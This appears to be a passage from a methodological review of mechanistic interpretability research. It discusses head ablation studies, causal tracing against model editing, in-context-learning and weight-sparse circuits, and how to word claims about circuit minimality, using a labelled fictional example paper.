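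The general benchmarks are all multiple-choice tests, while GSM8K and MBPP require the model to write out an answer. A head that helps with longer answers in general could therefore look specific to maths or coding. The best check would be to ablate the heads for each capability and measure every other capability, for example ablating the maths heads and measuring coding. Bair and colleagues leave those results blank, so their claim that models organise these capabilities in a modular way is largely untested.

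A second maths benchmark, made up of arithmetic questions, provides some of the missing evidence. The researchers score it by comparing the likelihoods of the possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Removing the GSM8K heads from Llama 3.1 8B lowered its arithmetic score by 60.2 points, so the need to write long answers can't be the whole explanation. In Llama 3.2 1B, however, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the GSM8K score by 22.8 points and the arithmetic score by only 2.0, so the heads in the smaller model don't seem to do arithmetic. There is no comparable check for the coding heads, because both coding benchmarks require the model to write programs.

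In this study, the conclusion depends on which other tasks are tested. Ablating head 0.14 in Llama 3.2 3B lowered accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP from 64.5% to 23.4%, about the level of guessing, but lowered GSM8K by only 1.3 points and HellaSwag by 1.5. It also lowered MMLU from 60.4% to 23.7%. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head is used for multiple-choice knowledge questions on any subject. Without the MMLU result, the head could have been mistaken for one specific to hazardous knowledge.

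A claim of specificity needs a large effect on the target task as well as small effects elsewhere, because removing heads that do nothing would also leave other tasks intact. Removing the five biology heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered scores by one point on the general benchmarks, but by only half a point on biology itself.

### What a head does on ordinary text

Benchmarks cover a small part of what a language model does, and accuracy changes only when an ablation changes an answer. To claim that a head does little beyond one capability, a researcher has to examine its effect on ordinary text.

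McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the behaviour of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small comes from copy suppression, its tendency to lower the score of a predicted token that has already appeared. At each position in a sample of web text, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From that output, they kept only the part that lowered the score of the token it came from, and they replaced the rest of the head's output with averages.

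This reduced version preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence against mean ablation of the whole head. The weights provide similar evidence, since for about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten whose scores the head lowers most.

These figures are good evidence that head 10.7 mainly does one thing, though almost a quarter of its effect remains unexplained. But a head with a single function isn't necessarily specific to one task, because copy suppression is useful wherever a model might wrongly repeat a word.

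Xu's results on a small model show that a head can matter to a task without being specific to it. In another of the six training runs, removing four heads lowered code-word recall from 84.3% to 15.1%, while removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect on recall. Removing the recall heads raised the loss on the stories (a measure of prediction error) by 0.12, compared with 0.10 for the control heads and 0.05 for another random set. Xu concludes that the recall heads mainly do recall because 0.12 is a small increase, but it means they are at least as important to the stories as the heads they were compared with.

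Nobody has reported a similar test for the maths heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Bair and colleagues note that earlier work had already found heads 15.13 and 16.21, which attend to the two numbers in an arithmetic expression. Attending to these numbers is a much narrower function than mathematical reasoning, and losing it could spoil a calculation even if all the reasoning took place elsewhere. It could also be one case of a more general function, such as retrieving particular kinds of words from the prompt. Accuracy on four benchmarks can't distinguish between these possibilities.

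### Locating a fact and editing it

Bair and colleagues suggest that localisation could help with targeted model editing. But research on factual recall has shown that the place where an intervention reveals a capability is not always the best place to change it.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced facts through GPT-2 XL using causal tracing, a form of denoising. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the subject's token embeddings, which made "Seattle" less likely. They then restored the original activations at one token and layer at a time and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

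Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token over a window of ten layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store factual associations. They then developed ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes a fact by rewriting the weights of one of these MLPs. Its success seemed to confirm that they had found where the facts are stored.

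Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested that inference in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They measured the tracing effect of each fact at several layers, edited the fact at those layers, and checked how well each edit worked. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero or slightly negative. The choice of layer predicted most of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result hardly improved the prediction.

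They also tried other editing goals. Tracing was most useful when the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject, a goal that closely resembles the tracing experiment. Even then, it explained only about 3% more of the variation than the layer did.

These results don't show that causal tracing measured its effect wrongly. An edit can succeed without changing the place where the original fact is stored. For example, a change in an early layer could alter the representation of the subject so that a later layer retrieves a different fact. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made, and knowing where a fact is stored may not help much in choosing where to edit.

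Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case in which optimised edits at random locations worked as well as aligning the full model. But Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that the right kind of localisation can help. They compared editing the components that look up facts with editing components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Edits to the lookup components held up better when the question format changed, and made the original facts harder to restore by retraining. Localisation may therefore be more useful for editing when it identifies what a component does as well as how much it affects the output.

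### "Minimal" for a model with two heads

The word "minimal" can also make a result seem to apply to more models than it does. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers from scratch on a symbolic version of the indirect-object task. Each prompt contains two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker for the answer. With six possible names, there are only 60 prompts.

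The models have no MLPs and no normalisation. A one-layer model with one head gives each of the two names in the prompt a probability of about 50%. A one-layer model with two heads always gives the right answer. One of its heads mostly raises the scores of both names, and the other mostly raises the right name's score relative to the wrong one's.

Here "minimal" means the smallest architecture in the experiment that learned the task. Every training batch contained all 60 prompts, so the perfect score doesn't show that the model can handle new ones. The one-head model might also have failed because of how it was trained rather than because one head can't compute the task.

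Adhikari suggests that circuits in large pretrained models may be more complex than the task requires because those models learn many tasks at once. This is plausible, but the size of the smallest network that can learn a task does not limit how small a circuit for it can be in GPT-2 small, which has different components and was trained differently. The three-edge circuit in GPT-2 small usually picks the right name with only one head and an MLP.

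The two results also use different scores. The comparison that researchers use for GPT-2 small checks only whether the right name has a higher logit than the repeated name, while Adhikari's test requires the right name to have a higher logit than every other token. Suppose one head attends equally to all three name positions and lowers a name's logit by 1 for each time the name appears. The right name ends up at −1 and the repeated name at −2, but the four names that are not in the prompt stay at 0. This one-head model would score 100% on the two-name comparison and 0% on Adhikari's test.

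## Two attempts at a full circuit

A study that identifies five attention heads involved in maths doesn't show what the rest of the model contributes. Two recent studies try to explain a whole behaviour, from the prompt to the answer. One traces how three ordinary language models learn a labelling rule from examples. The other trains unusual models whose circuits are small enough to draw in full.

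### A lookup table inside the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Suppose a prompt lists twelve sentences, with "bar" after each complaint and "foo" after each compliment, and then gives a new complaint. A capable model answers "bar", although the word had no such meaning in its training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B do this. It is a recent preprint, so other groups have had little time to check it.

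In their account, the model builds something like a lookup table and then consults it. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, this takes six steps:

1. About twenty writer heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence (complaint or compliment) to the label that follows it. That position then holds both a label and its class.
2. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether any label has occurred twice. Other heads collect this signal at the end of the prompt, where it acts as a gate.
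3. Two heads, 22.10 and 23.26, supply much of the information about the new sentence's class.
4. About ninety reader heads attend from the end of the prompt to the labels whose stored class matches, and copy those labels.
5. Heads in the last six layers, together with late MLPs, turn what the readers collected into scores.
6. About two dozen "brake" heads lower the score of whichever label came last, which offsets the readers' preference for recent labels.

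The gate works because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. A reader that finds nothing to copy still has to attend somewhere, and these readers fall back on the first token of the prompt, called the attention sink. Gao and Gao describe the share of attention that a reader gives to matching labels as

m = n·eᴸ / (n·eᴸ + (N − n) + r + eˢ)

Here n of the N labels match, L is the attention score of a matching label, S is the score of the sink, r covers all other tokens, and the other labels score 0. If six of twelve labels match, and L = 1, S = 4 and r = 0, the matching labels get 21% of the attention. Lowering S to 2 raises their share to 55%. When Gao and Gao added the gate signal to prompts without a repeated label, the sink's score in three strong readers fell by between 1.75 and 3.65 relative to the matching labels.

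### Twin prompts, random heads and fresh draws

Most of the evidence comes from twins, which are pairs of prompts whose tokens match except in one place. Activation patching between twins measures how much of the difference in the answer each activation accounts for. The score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. For one-token labels, this equals the logit difference.

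Exchanging "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt lowered the score by 7.18 nats in Qwen. Copying everything that other tokens read from the label positions, at every layer, reproduced the fall exactly. Gao and Gao prove that the exact match would occur in any transformer, even one with random weights, because the two prompts differ only at the label positions.

The partial copies are more informative. An attention head uses keys to select where to attend and values to determine what it copies. When the labels were exchanged, the values read by eight strong readers accounted for 2.16 nats of the fall, while their keys had a small effect in the opposite direction. When one sentence changed class but kept its label, the keys accounted for 0.55 nats and the values for almost nothing. The readers therefore find an entry by its class and copy its label. Replacing a sentence with another of the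 same class and length moved the answer by only 0.08 nats, so the effect doesn't come from changing the wording.

Gao and Gao chose each set of heads on one sample of prompts, then used a fresh sample to compare removing that set with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. Removing twenty readers lowered the score by 0.74 nats, while removing random heads left it almost unchanged. Removing 24 brakes raised the score by 1.39 nats, roughly tripling the intact model's average of 0.68, while removing random heads raised it by 0.22. Because the fresh prompts use the same pools of sentences, this test guards against choosing heads that looked important by luck, but it hardly tests whether the results hold for new wording.

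Individual writer heads failed this kind of test. Removing six named writer heads had no more effect than removing six random heads from the same layers, so the control doesn't support the claim that the model stores the class in those six. No single writer head accounts for more than 5% of the effect, though the top twenty together account for 64% to 92%.

### Why a few heads can't produce the answer

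No head in Qwen3-4B directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the right label's lead. If attention heads supply a lead of 1.3 nats, which makes the right label 3.7 times as probable as the wrong one, at least seven of them must contribute. A 1.3-nat change between two prompts needs at least four heads, because one head's contribution can change by up to 0.4 nats, from +0.2 to −0.2. In practice, 14 heads account for half of such a change and 46 for 80% of it.

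This bound covers only what a head writes directly to the output. A head can have a larger effect by passing information to other heads, as heads 22.10 and 23.26 do. Together they account for 0.53 nats of the 1.33-nat change when the new sentence switches class. A step in the computation can therefore depend on two heads even though the final answer depends on many.

The bound also doesn't explain why there are about ninety readers, since all the attention heads in the readers' layers together write only 0.14 nats directly. Gao and Gao tested whether amplifying a few readers could make up for removing others. On one type of label, removing seventeen of the top twenty readers lowered the score by 0.89 nats. Amplifying the remaining three by a factor of four still left the score 0.46 nats below normal, and a factor of eight made it worse. The other readers must supply something that those three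 lack. It is still not known why training spread the work across so many readers.

### What "complete" means for 189 heads

Gao and Gao tested whether the named heads suffice by keeping them and the late MLPs at the last position of the prompt. They replaced the output of every other head there with either an average over comparable prompts or the value from one such prompt. All earlier positions ran normally, including those where the writers store the classes, so the test covers how the model reads the table but not how it builds it.

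The first set for Qwen had 67 heads. Gao and Gao then ablated heads one at a time to look for more, which brought the set to 79. When the replacement values came from other prompts, these heads kept 49% of the score with the labels "foo" and "bar" and 59% with "zorp" and "quil".

Part of the shortfall came from the first twenty layers. Of their 640 heads, 636 changed the score by less than 0.02 nats when ablated alone at the last position. Removing all the unnamed heads together lowered the score by 0.16 nats with one pair of labels and 0.29 with the other. Gao and Gao treat this contribution as the circuit's input because they found no distinct part to name. This boundary is reasonable for describing the lookup, but it leaves out some of what the model uses for the task.

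They reached 189 heads only after a further search with real words as labels, such as "animal" and "food". In the other two models, smaller sets were enough to match or exceed the intact score:

| Model | Heads in model | First set | Set that reproduced the behaviour | Score relative to intact model, foo/bar | Score relative to intact model, zorp/quil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1,152 | 67 | 189 | +0.89 | +1.26 |
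| SmolLM3-3B | 576 | 95 | 107 | +0.62 | +0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 94 | 111 | +0.09 | +0.68 |

Random sets did much worse, so the named heads can read the table. But the circuits overshoot the intact model's score. With "foo" and "bar", the intact Qwen scored 0.55 and its 189-head circuit scored 1.44. If faithfulness means staying close to the model, as it did in 2022, the 189-head circuit is less faithful than the 79-head set, which fell short by 0.28.

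Gao and Gao use "complete" to mean that removing the unnamed heads at the last position no longer lowers the score in the layers where the lookup happens. Removing them raises it, because on balance they act as further brakes. A complete circuit in the 2022 sense would have to include those heads, since the intact model uses them. It would also have to match the model when the same heads are removed from both, and the preprint doesn't report that comparison.

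The result also depends heavily on the replacement values. When these were averages over ordinary text, the named heads did no better than random heads or no heads at all. In an earlier version of the test, the replacement values often came, by mistake, from the same sentences with a different pair of labels. The 79-head circuit then seemed to beat the model by 0.49 nats with "foo" and "bar". With the mistake corrected, it fell short of the model by 0.28 nats.

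### Models trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained their own transformers on Python code rather than analysing an ordinary model. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

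They tested the models on 20 simple choices between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask over the model's nodes to minimise a combination of task error and circuit size. A node is much smaller than a head, for example a single neuron or one channel of an attention head, and an edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. They mean-ablated the nodes outside the circuit, using averages over the training text. They then searched for the circuit size at which the error reached a target, usually a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

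Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits with the same loss in a dense model that predicts code equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, which supports sufficiency, and removing its nodes from the full model severely damaged performance, which supports necessity.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another identifies which kind it is. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the two attention channels to the rest of the network.

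A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text and compares the result with a threshold. If the model works this way, a long nested list should dilute the average and cause the model to close it with one bracket instead of two. The unpruned model made this mistake. It also made the opposite mistake, closing a flat list with two brackets, after a code comment with unmatched opening brackets. These tests are unusually good evidence for a circuit because they use it to predict where the unpruned model will fail.

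The researchers simplified the bracket circuit by hand. One attention layer largely repeats the work of an earlier one, so they removed it and amplified the earlier layer's signal to compensate. The resulting circuit is smaller and easier to understand, but it is incomplete because it omits a redundant part that the model uses.

Models with sparse weights also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones, in both training and use, to perform comparably. Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect such models to reach frontier capability.

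### A small circuit for a nonsense task

Training a mask can create a circuit that the full model doesn't use. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports that sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one. Drori then tried the same kind of pruning on a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods", the circuit had to output "when" for a female name and "is" for a male one. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy. That is more than the ten or so needed for the ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she", but still few enough that the circuit could be mistaken for a discovery.

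Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The two people had opposite genders in every sentence used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the full model still chose the correct pronoun 81% of the time, so it can't rely on the opposite of the second name's gender. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that does rely on it.

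Pruning can succeed with so few nodes partly because the final normalisation amplifies whatever is left, as it does in self-repair. When Drori held the normalisation at its original scale, the circuits became much larger, though they did not always generalise better.

These experiments used two-layer models and zero ablation, while the OpenAI study used mean ablation. Drori suspects that mean ablation would have given more faithful circuits but added about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Because of these differences, the results don't show that the OpenAI circuits are wrong, and the successful predictions about brackets support at least one of them. Still, the results show that small size and low task loss are weak evidence by themselves that a circuit is faithful. A comment on the post suggests a harder test, in which an optimiser chooses which nodes outside the circuit to ablate so that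 the circuit performs as badly as possible.

### From sparse models to ordinary ones

A circuit found in a weight-sparse model may not describe an ordinary model that does the same task. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate between their activations and those of a dense model. They changed a node in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, then used the bridges to apply the change to the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

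This shows that the dense model represents the type of quotation mark in a form that the bridge can reach, but not that it computes or uses that information through the same few steps. The training also pushed the two models to correspond, so the result is weaker evidence about sparse models trained separately. Similarly capable dense models also made mistakes on long lists, but different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs.

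Removing weights from a finished model doesn't seem to have the same effect as training with few weights. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that circuits in four pruned vision transformers were slightly larger than in the original, using 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more of the nodes at matched fidelity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights can be explained on their own in models trained to be sparse, but not in dense models. The small circuits may therefore come largely from the training method.

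Ordinary models may still be less tangled than this contrast suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for circuits as the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to separate a model's concepts. If that holds widely, researchers may be able to look for fine-grained circuits without first training a special model.

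### The work beyond a localisation

| Extra work | In-context learning | Weight-sparse models |
|---|---|---|
| Paths between parts | Patching one group of heads while blocking later routes | Tracing individual nonzero weights |
| Controls | Random heads from the same layers, and twins whose answer should not change | Dense models with the same pretraining loss |
| Held-out tests | Fresh prompts, other labels, and different numbers of examples | Prompts on which the bracket circuit should fail |
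| Remainder | Many small early effects, and part of the gate's signal | Everything outside the circuit, held at its average |

Tracing the paths took the most additional work in the in-context study, and they are still only partly explained. In Qwen, copying the outputs of twenty readers from a twin produced about 60% of the twin's full effect. Between a quarter and a third of this passed through later attention heads, about 40% passed through late MLPs, and the rest reached the output directly. In Llama, blocking the later routes didn't reduce the effect, so the wiring differs between models. The sixteen repetition heads supply only about half of the gate's signal, and Gao and Gao don't know where the other half comes from.

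They fitted the attention formula on prompts with twelve examples and tested it on held-out prompts. It predicted the readers' attention well when each class had only one example, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen. With eighteen examples, the median error was 0.15, twice the limit they had set. The readers divided a nearly fixed amount of attention among the additional matches, which the formula doesn't allow for. The account applies to short sentences with at most twelve examples, and mostly to two classes.

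Neither study proves minimality. Gao and Gao don't claim it, since no single reader or brake is necessary in the intact model. They also didn't run the weaker 2022 test, which removes other heads first.

In the OpenAI study, a "minimal" circuit is the smallest one the search found for a given loss. This shows only that a circuit of that size exists. The search left in some nodes with a negligible effect, which the researchers removed by hand, so its raw output isn't reliably even locally minimal. The 12-node string circuit has only 4,096 subsets, and testing them all would show whether it is subset-minimal for that task, loss and ablation. Showing cardinal minimality would also require ruling out every smaller circuit that includes nodes outside these 12.

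## How to word a localisation claim and its limits

Suppose a four-page paper is titled "The Minimal Circuit for Subject–Verb Agreement in GPT-2 Small". The paper, its results and its heads A to D are fictional, but real papers contain the same kinds of mistake.

The researchers want to know how the model predicts "is" after "The pilot near the lakes" and "are" after "The pilots near the lake". They use 200 prompts from one template, "The NOUN near the NOUN", and score the model by the logit difference between the right verb and the wrong one. To find a circuit, they start with all 144 attention heads and work from the last layer to the first. They mean-ablate each head in turn and leave it ablated if the remaining heads keep at least 90% of the model's score. The MLPs run normally throughout. Two heads, A and B, remain unablated.

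| Heads running normally | Average score | Share of full score |
|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 2.50 | 100% |
| All except A and B | 0.30 | 12% |
| Only A and B | 2.30 | 92% |
| Only A | 0.90 | 36% |
| Only B | 1.50 | 60% |
| None | 0.10 | 4% |

The abstract begins, "We show that two attention heads are the minimal circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small." The limitations paragraph reads, "As with all interpretability research, our analysis covers a limited set of prompts and a single model. Other components may also play a role. We leave further tasks to future work."

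### A revision without new experiments

These results would support a good short paper under a different title. "The" implies that no other set of heads would do as well, but the researchers stopped searching once they had found one set. "Circuit" implies that they traced a route from the subject to the verb, but they did not, and all twelve MLPs could have contributed. "Subject–verb agreement" covers questions, relative clauses and thousands of verbs, but the prompts have only one structure and two verb forms.

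An accurate title would be "Two Attention Heads Affect Subject–Verb Agreement on One Template in GPT-2 Small". The abstract could say, "On 200 prompts that the model answers correctly, mean-ablating two attention heads lowers the average logit difference from 2.50 to 0.30. With all MLPs running, the two heads alone keep 92% of the score. Greedy pruning found no smaller set that keeps at least 90%."

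The verbs in a localisation claim matter as much as the nouns. Joshi and colleagues treat "ablating X degrades Y" as matching what an intervention shows, unlike "performs" or "encodes". They cite two papers as good examples of careful wording. In both, the verbs mostly describe how a method performed, not what the model does internally.

"Heads A and B compute agreement" would also be a claim about the heads' role, which an ablation does not establish. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from zebra finches in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Briefly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream regions, so its effect does not show what the silenced region itself does.

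Hu and colleagues advise supporting a claim about a component's role by stating the operation it performs and testing what follows from it. If head B copies the subject's number to the end of the sentence, replacing its output with its output from a prompt with a plural subject should push the model towards "are". Changing only the last noun should leave B's contribution about the same.

### "We found no smaller set" and "minimal"

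Suppose that head A adds 0.80 to the score, B adds 1.40, C adds 2.20 and D subtracts 2.00, while the other heads add almost nothing. Added to the score of 0.10 without any heads, these contributions reproduce every row of the table.

If D is in the last layer and C is in the layer before it, the search reaches D first. Removing D raises the score to 4.50, so the search drops it. Removing C then lowers the score to 2.30, which is still 92% of the original, so the search drops C too. It then has to keep both A and B. But head C alone would also score 2.30, the same as A and B together.

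"Greedy pruning found no smaller set that keeps at least 90%" is still true, because it describes only what the search found. The pair is also subset-minimal, since A alone, B alone and no heads each keep less than 90%. But most readers would take "minimal" to mean that no smaller set works, which is false here.

Ablating A and B together breaks the model, and neither head is enough alone. If adding heads never hurt, it would follow that any working set must include A or B, and that the smallest must have two heads. But D does hurt here, and with A and B gone it cancels most of C's contribution.

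The sentence about greedy pruning should also give the order of the search and say "at least 90%", because the search accepted a set of heads that scored 180%. Without "at least", a reader might think "90% faithfulness" means staying within 10% of the model's score.

When the set has only two heads, it is easy to check whether a smaller one exists. The only smaller sets are the 144 single heads and the empty set, and the researchers have already tested three of these 145. Testing the other 142 would either reveal C or justify the sentence "no single head keeps 90% of the score".

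Some papers use "minimality" to mean size. Khadka defines it as the number of edges a circuit retains. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, his search returned 480 edges, or 440 after brief extra training. The 480-edge circuit included 11 of the 12 heads that earlier research had named for this task, so a paper localising the mechanism to two heads would have to explain what the others do. On a simple logic task, the extra training reduced the circuit from 1,175 edges to 290 and raised its faithfulness from 0.826 to 0.920. "Size" would be a better name for this measure, since the larger circuit was far from minimal.

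### Evidence and wording for each claim

The wording in this table applies to the fictional paper's template, score and mean ablation, with all MLPs running. A real claim has to state these conditions. Some of the wording is justified only after tests the researchers have not yet run.

| Claim | Evidence required | Permitted wording | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an effect | A change in score after intervening on the heads, with its uncertainty | "Ablating A and B changes the score" | No change on fresh prompts from the template |
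| Necessary | A large fall when only these heads are off | "Without A and B, the model keeps 12% of its score on average" | A repeat in which the model keeps most of its score |
| Sufficient | A high score with all other heads off, and a low one with every head off | "A and B keep 92% of the score without the other heads" | A score almost as high with A and B off too |
| Specific | Random heads from the same layers, other tasks and ordinary text | "A and B matter more than other pairs in their layers, and little to tasks X and Y" | A random pair that does as much damage, or an equal fall on X or Y |
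| Complete | Removal of the same components from the circuit and the model, for many choices of components | "The circuit matched the model after each of the N removals we tried" | One removal that breaks the circuit but not the model |
| Quasi-minimal | One member whose removal makes the set fail | "At least one of these heads is indispensable to the set" | A set that still passes whichever single head is off |
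| Locally minimal | Removal of each member separately | "The set fails without any one of its heads" | One head that the set can lose |
| Subset-minimal | A test of every smaller selection from the set | "No smaller selection from these heads keeps 90%" | A group of heads that the set can lose together |
| Cardinally minimal | A test of every smaller set in the model, or a proof that none works | "No single head keeps 90%" | Any smaller set that works, such as head C |

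"Necessary" here refers only to an average over prompts.

### Describing the prompts

Every experiment uses "a limited set of prompts", the phrase in the original limitations paragraph. A useful description of the prompts lets readers judge whether the claim covers a new sentence.

| Feature | What the fictional paper should state |
|---|---|
| Templates | One, "The NOUN near the NOUN" |
| Vocabulary | 20 nouns with regular plurals, and only the verbs "is" and "are" |
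| Filtering | 200 of 260 prompts, kept because the model preferred the right verb |
| Length | Five tokens, with the subject always second |
| Language | English |
| Held-out variants | None so far |
| Not tested | Other verbs and tenses, longer sentences, other languages, other models |

Length matters because a head that always attends to the second token would find the subject in all 200 prompts but fail on a sentence that began with "Yesterday".

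Filtering on correct answers can change the mix of prompts. Suppose the two nouns match in number in half of the 260 prompts, and the model gets 120 of those 130 right but only 80 of the other 130. After filtering, the nouns match in 60% of the prompts, so a circuit that ignores the subject and follows the last noun is right 60% of the time instead of 50%. This could be why the score stays slightly above zero with every head ablated. The paper should report the number of prompts it discarded and, if possible, the result on all 260.

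The researchers also chose heads A and B because those heads did well on these prompts, so measuring their effect on the same prompts will tend to overstate it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* warns that estimates from a fixed sample can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses along the way. Measuring the effect on fresh prompts avoids this.

### Reporting controls and other tasks

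Suppose the researchers now run the missing checks. They ablate A and B on new prompts and on other tasks, using 200 prompts for each.

| Test | Intact model | Without A and B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 2.50 | 0.30 | −88% |
| Same template, new nouns | 2.40 | 0.36 | −85% |
| New template, "The pilot who painted the lakes" | 2.00 | 1.36 | −32% |
| Choosing "it" or "they" | 2.00 | 1.10 | −45% |
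| Indirect object | 3.50 | 3.40 | −3% |

They also ablate random pairs of heads. A and B are in different layers, each with eleven other heads, so there are 121 pairs that have one head from each layer and include neither A nor B. On the original prompts, ablating these pairs lowers the score by 0.01 on average and 0.06 at most, compared with 2.20 for A and B.

The result does not depend on the original nouns, and A and B matter far more than their neighbours. But "agreement heads" would be a misleading name for them, because they matter more for choosing a pronoun than for agreement on the second template. They may carry information about whether a noun is singular or plural, which several tasks could use. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens* points out that a bottleneck is necessary for every computation that passes through it but does not implement any particular one.

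Saying only that "the heads had little effect on other tasks" would hide all this, so the paper should name both tasks and give both numbers, including the one that counts against specificity. It also can't say that A and B do little else, because the researchers have not measured the heads' effect on ordinary text.

The result also depends on the ablation method. A and B keep 92% of the score when the other heads take average values, but 70% when those heads take their values from another prompt. Reporting both figures shows the size of this dependence. Agreement between two ablations would not be independent confirmation, however. Mechanistic Validity does not count zero and mean ablation as independent because they share the same sources of error, and it suggests combining an intervention with an analysis of the model's weights.

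Finally, the researchers test each head alone and find that C keeps 92% of the score. This result disproves the original title, but the revised title is still true.

### Limitations and disclaimers

To check a limitations paragraph, a writer can assume that every sentence in it is true and then reread the title. The fictional paper originally conceded that "other components may also play a role". If they do, A and B are not the whole circuit, and the title is wrong. This disclaimer gives the researchers something to point to if anyone objects, but it leaves the overclaim in the title, where most people will read it.

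If a limitation narrows the claim, the title or abstract has to change too. With the new results, the paper could read as follows.

| Part | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Title | The Minimal Circuit for Subject–Verb Agreement in GPT-2 Small | Two Attention Heads Affect Verb and Pronoun Number in GPT-2 Small |
| Abstract | We show that two attention heads are the minimal circuit for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. | In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating two attention heads lowers the model's preference for the right verb by 88% on one English template and 32% on another. It also weakens the choice between "it" and "they" by 45%. Without the other heads, the pair keeps 92% of the score on the first template, but so does a third head alone. |
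| Limitations | Our analysis covers a limited set of prompts and a single model. Other components may also play a role. | We tested only "is" and "are" after short English noun phrases, on prompts that the intact model answered correctly. The heads' effect is much smaller on the second template. The pair keeps only 70% of the score when ablated heads take values from other prompts. All MLPs ran normally, and we did not trace a full circuit or test completeness. We did not test longer sentences, other languages or other models. |

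Joshi and colleagues gave no credit for qualifications later in a paper, because readers who skim the abstract, such as policymakers, may never reach the discussion. Researchers who use "the circuit" only to mean the one they found can avoid ambiguity by writing "our circuit" or "a circuit".

Vague limitations are also hard to interpret. Lin and Liu had two raters judge from the abstracts of 30 papers whether each paper disclosed the assumptions behind its causal claims. The raters agreed on only 57% of the papers, and they differed over whether informal remarks about limitations counted as partial disclosure.

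### Existing guidance

Lin and Liu propose that a paper say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, what kind of evidence supports it. The main text should number the assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion changes if an assumption fails. For the fictional paper, one assumption would be that mean ablation removes all information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If it does not, the heads outside the pair may still be contributing.

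Lin and Liu expect the objection that such sections will become boilerplate, and answer that reviewers should distinguish substantive assumptions from routine ones. Their finding that none of the 30 papers has a section on these assumptions is weaker than it looks, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, and so could not have seen one. In an audit of ten papers, a single coder also searched the main text and found no such section.

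The case for listing the choices behind an analysis is stronger. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports that 73% of pairs of defensible analyses of one model and task led to different claims. The most common claim (41%) was that the behaviour depends on many components in early layers, and the next (28%) was that it depends on a few components in late layers. If a paper reports only one of these analyses, without its settings, readers won't learn from it that another defensible analysis leads to a different claim.

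*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for a public platform where researchers would continuously review results and develop shared guidelines. It starts from two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same network behaviour. A third paper showed that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made the two explanations impossible to compare.

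They include a ten-item checklist for claims about minimal circuits and a tool that asks a language model whether a written explanation gives clear evidence for each item. In a trial, a toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit passed eight items, including sufficiency, necessity, held-out data and comparison with null baselines. The two it failed were repeating the analysis from different random starting points and exploring ties during greedy pruning, where removing either of two heads looks equally harmless.

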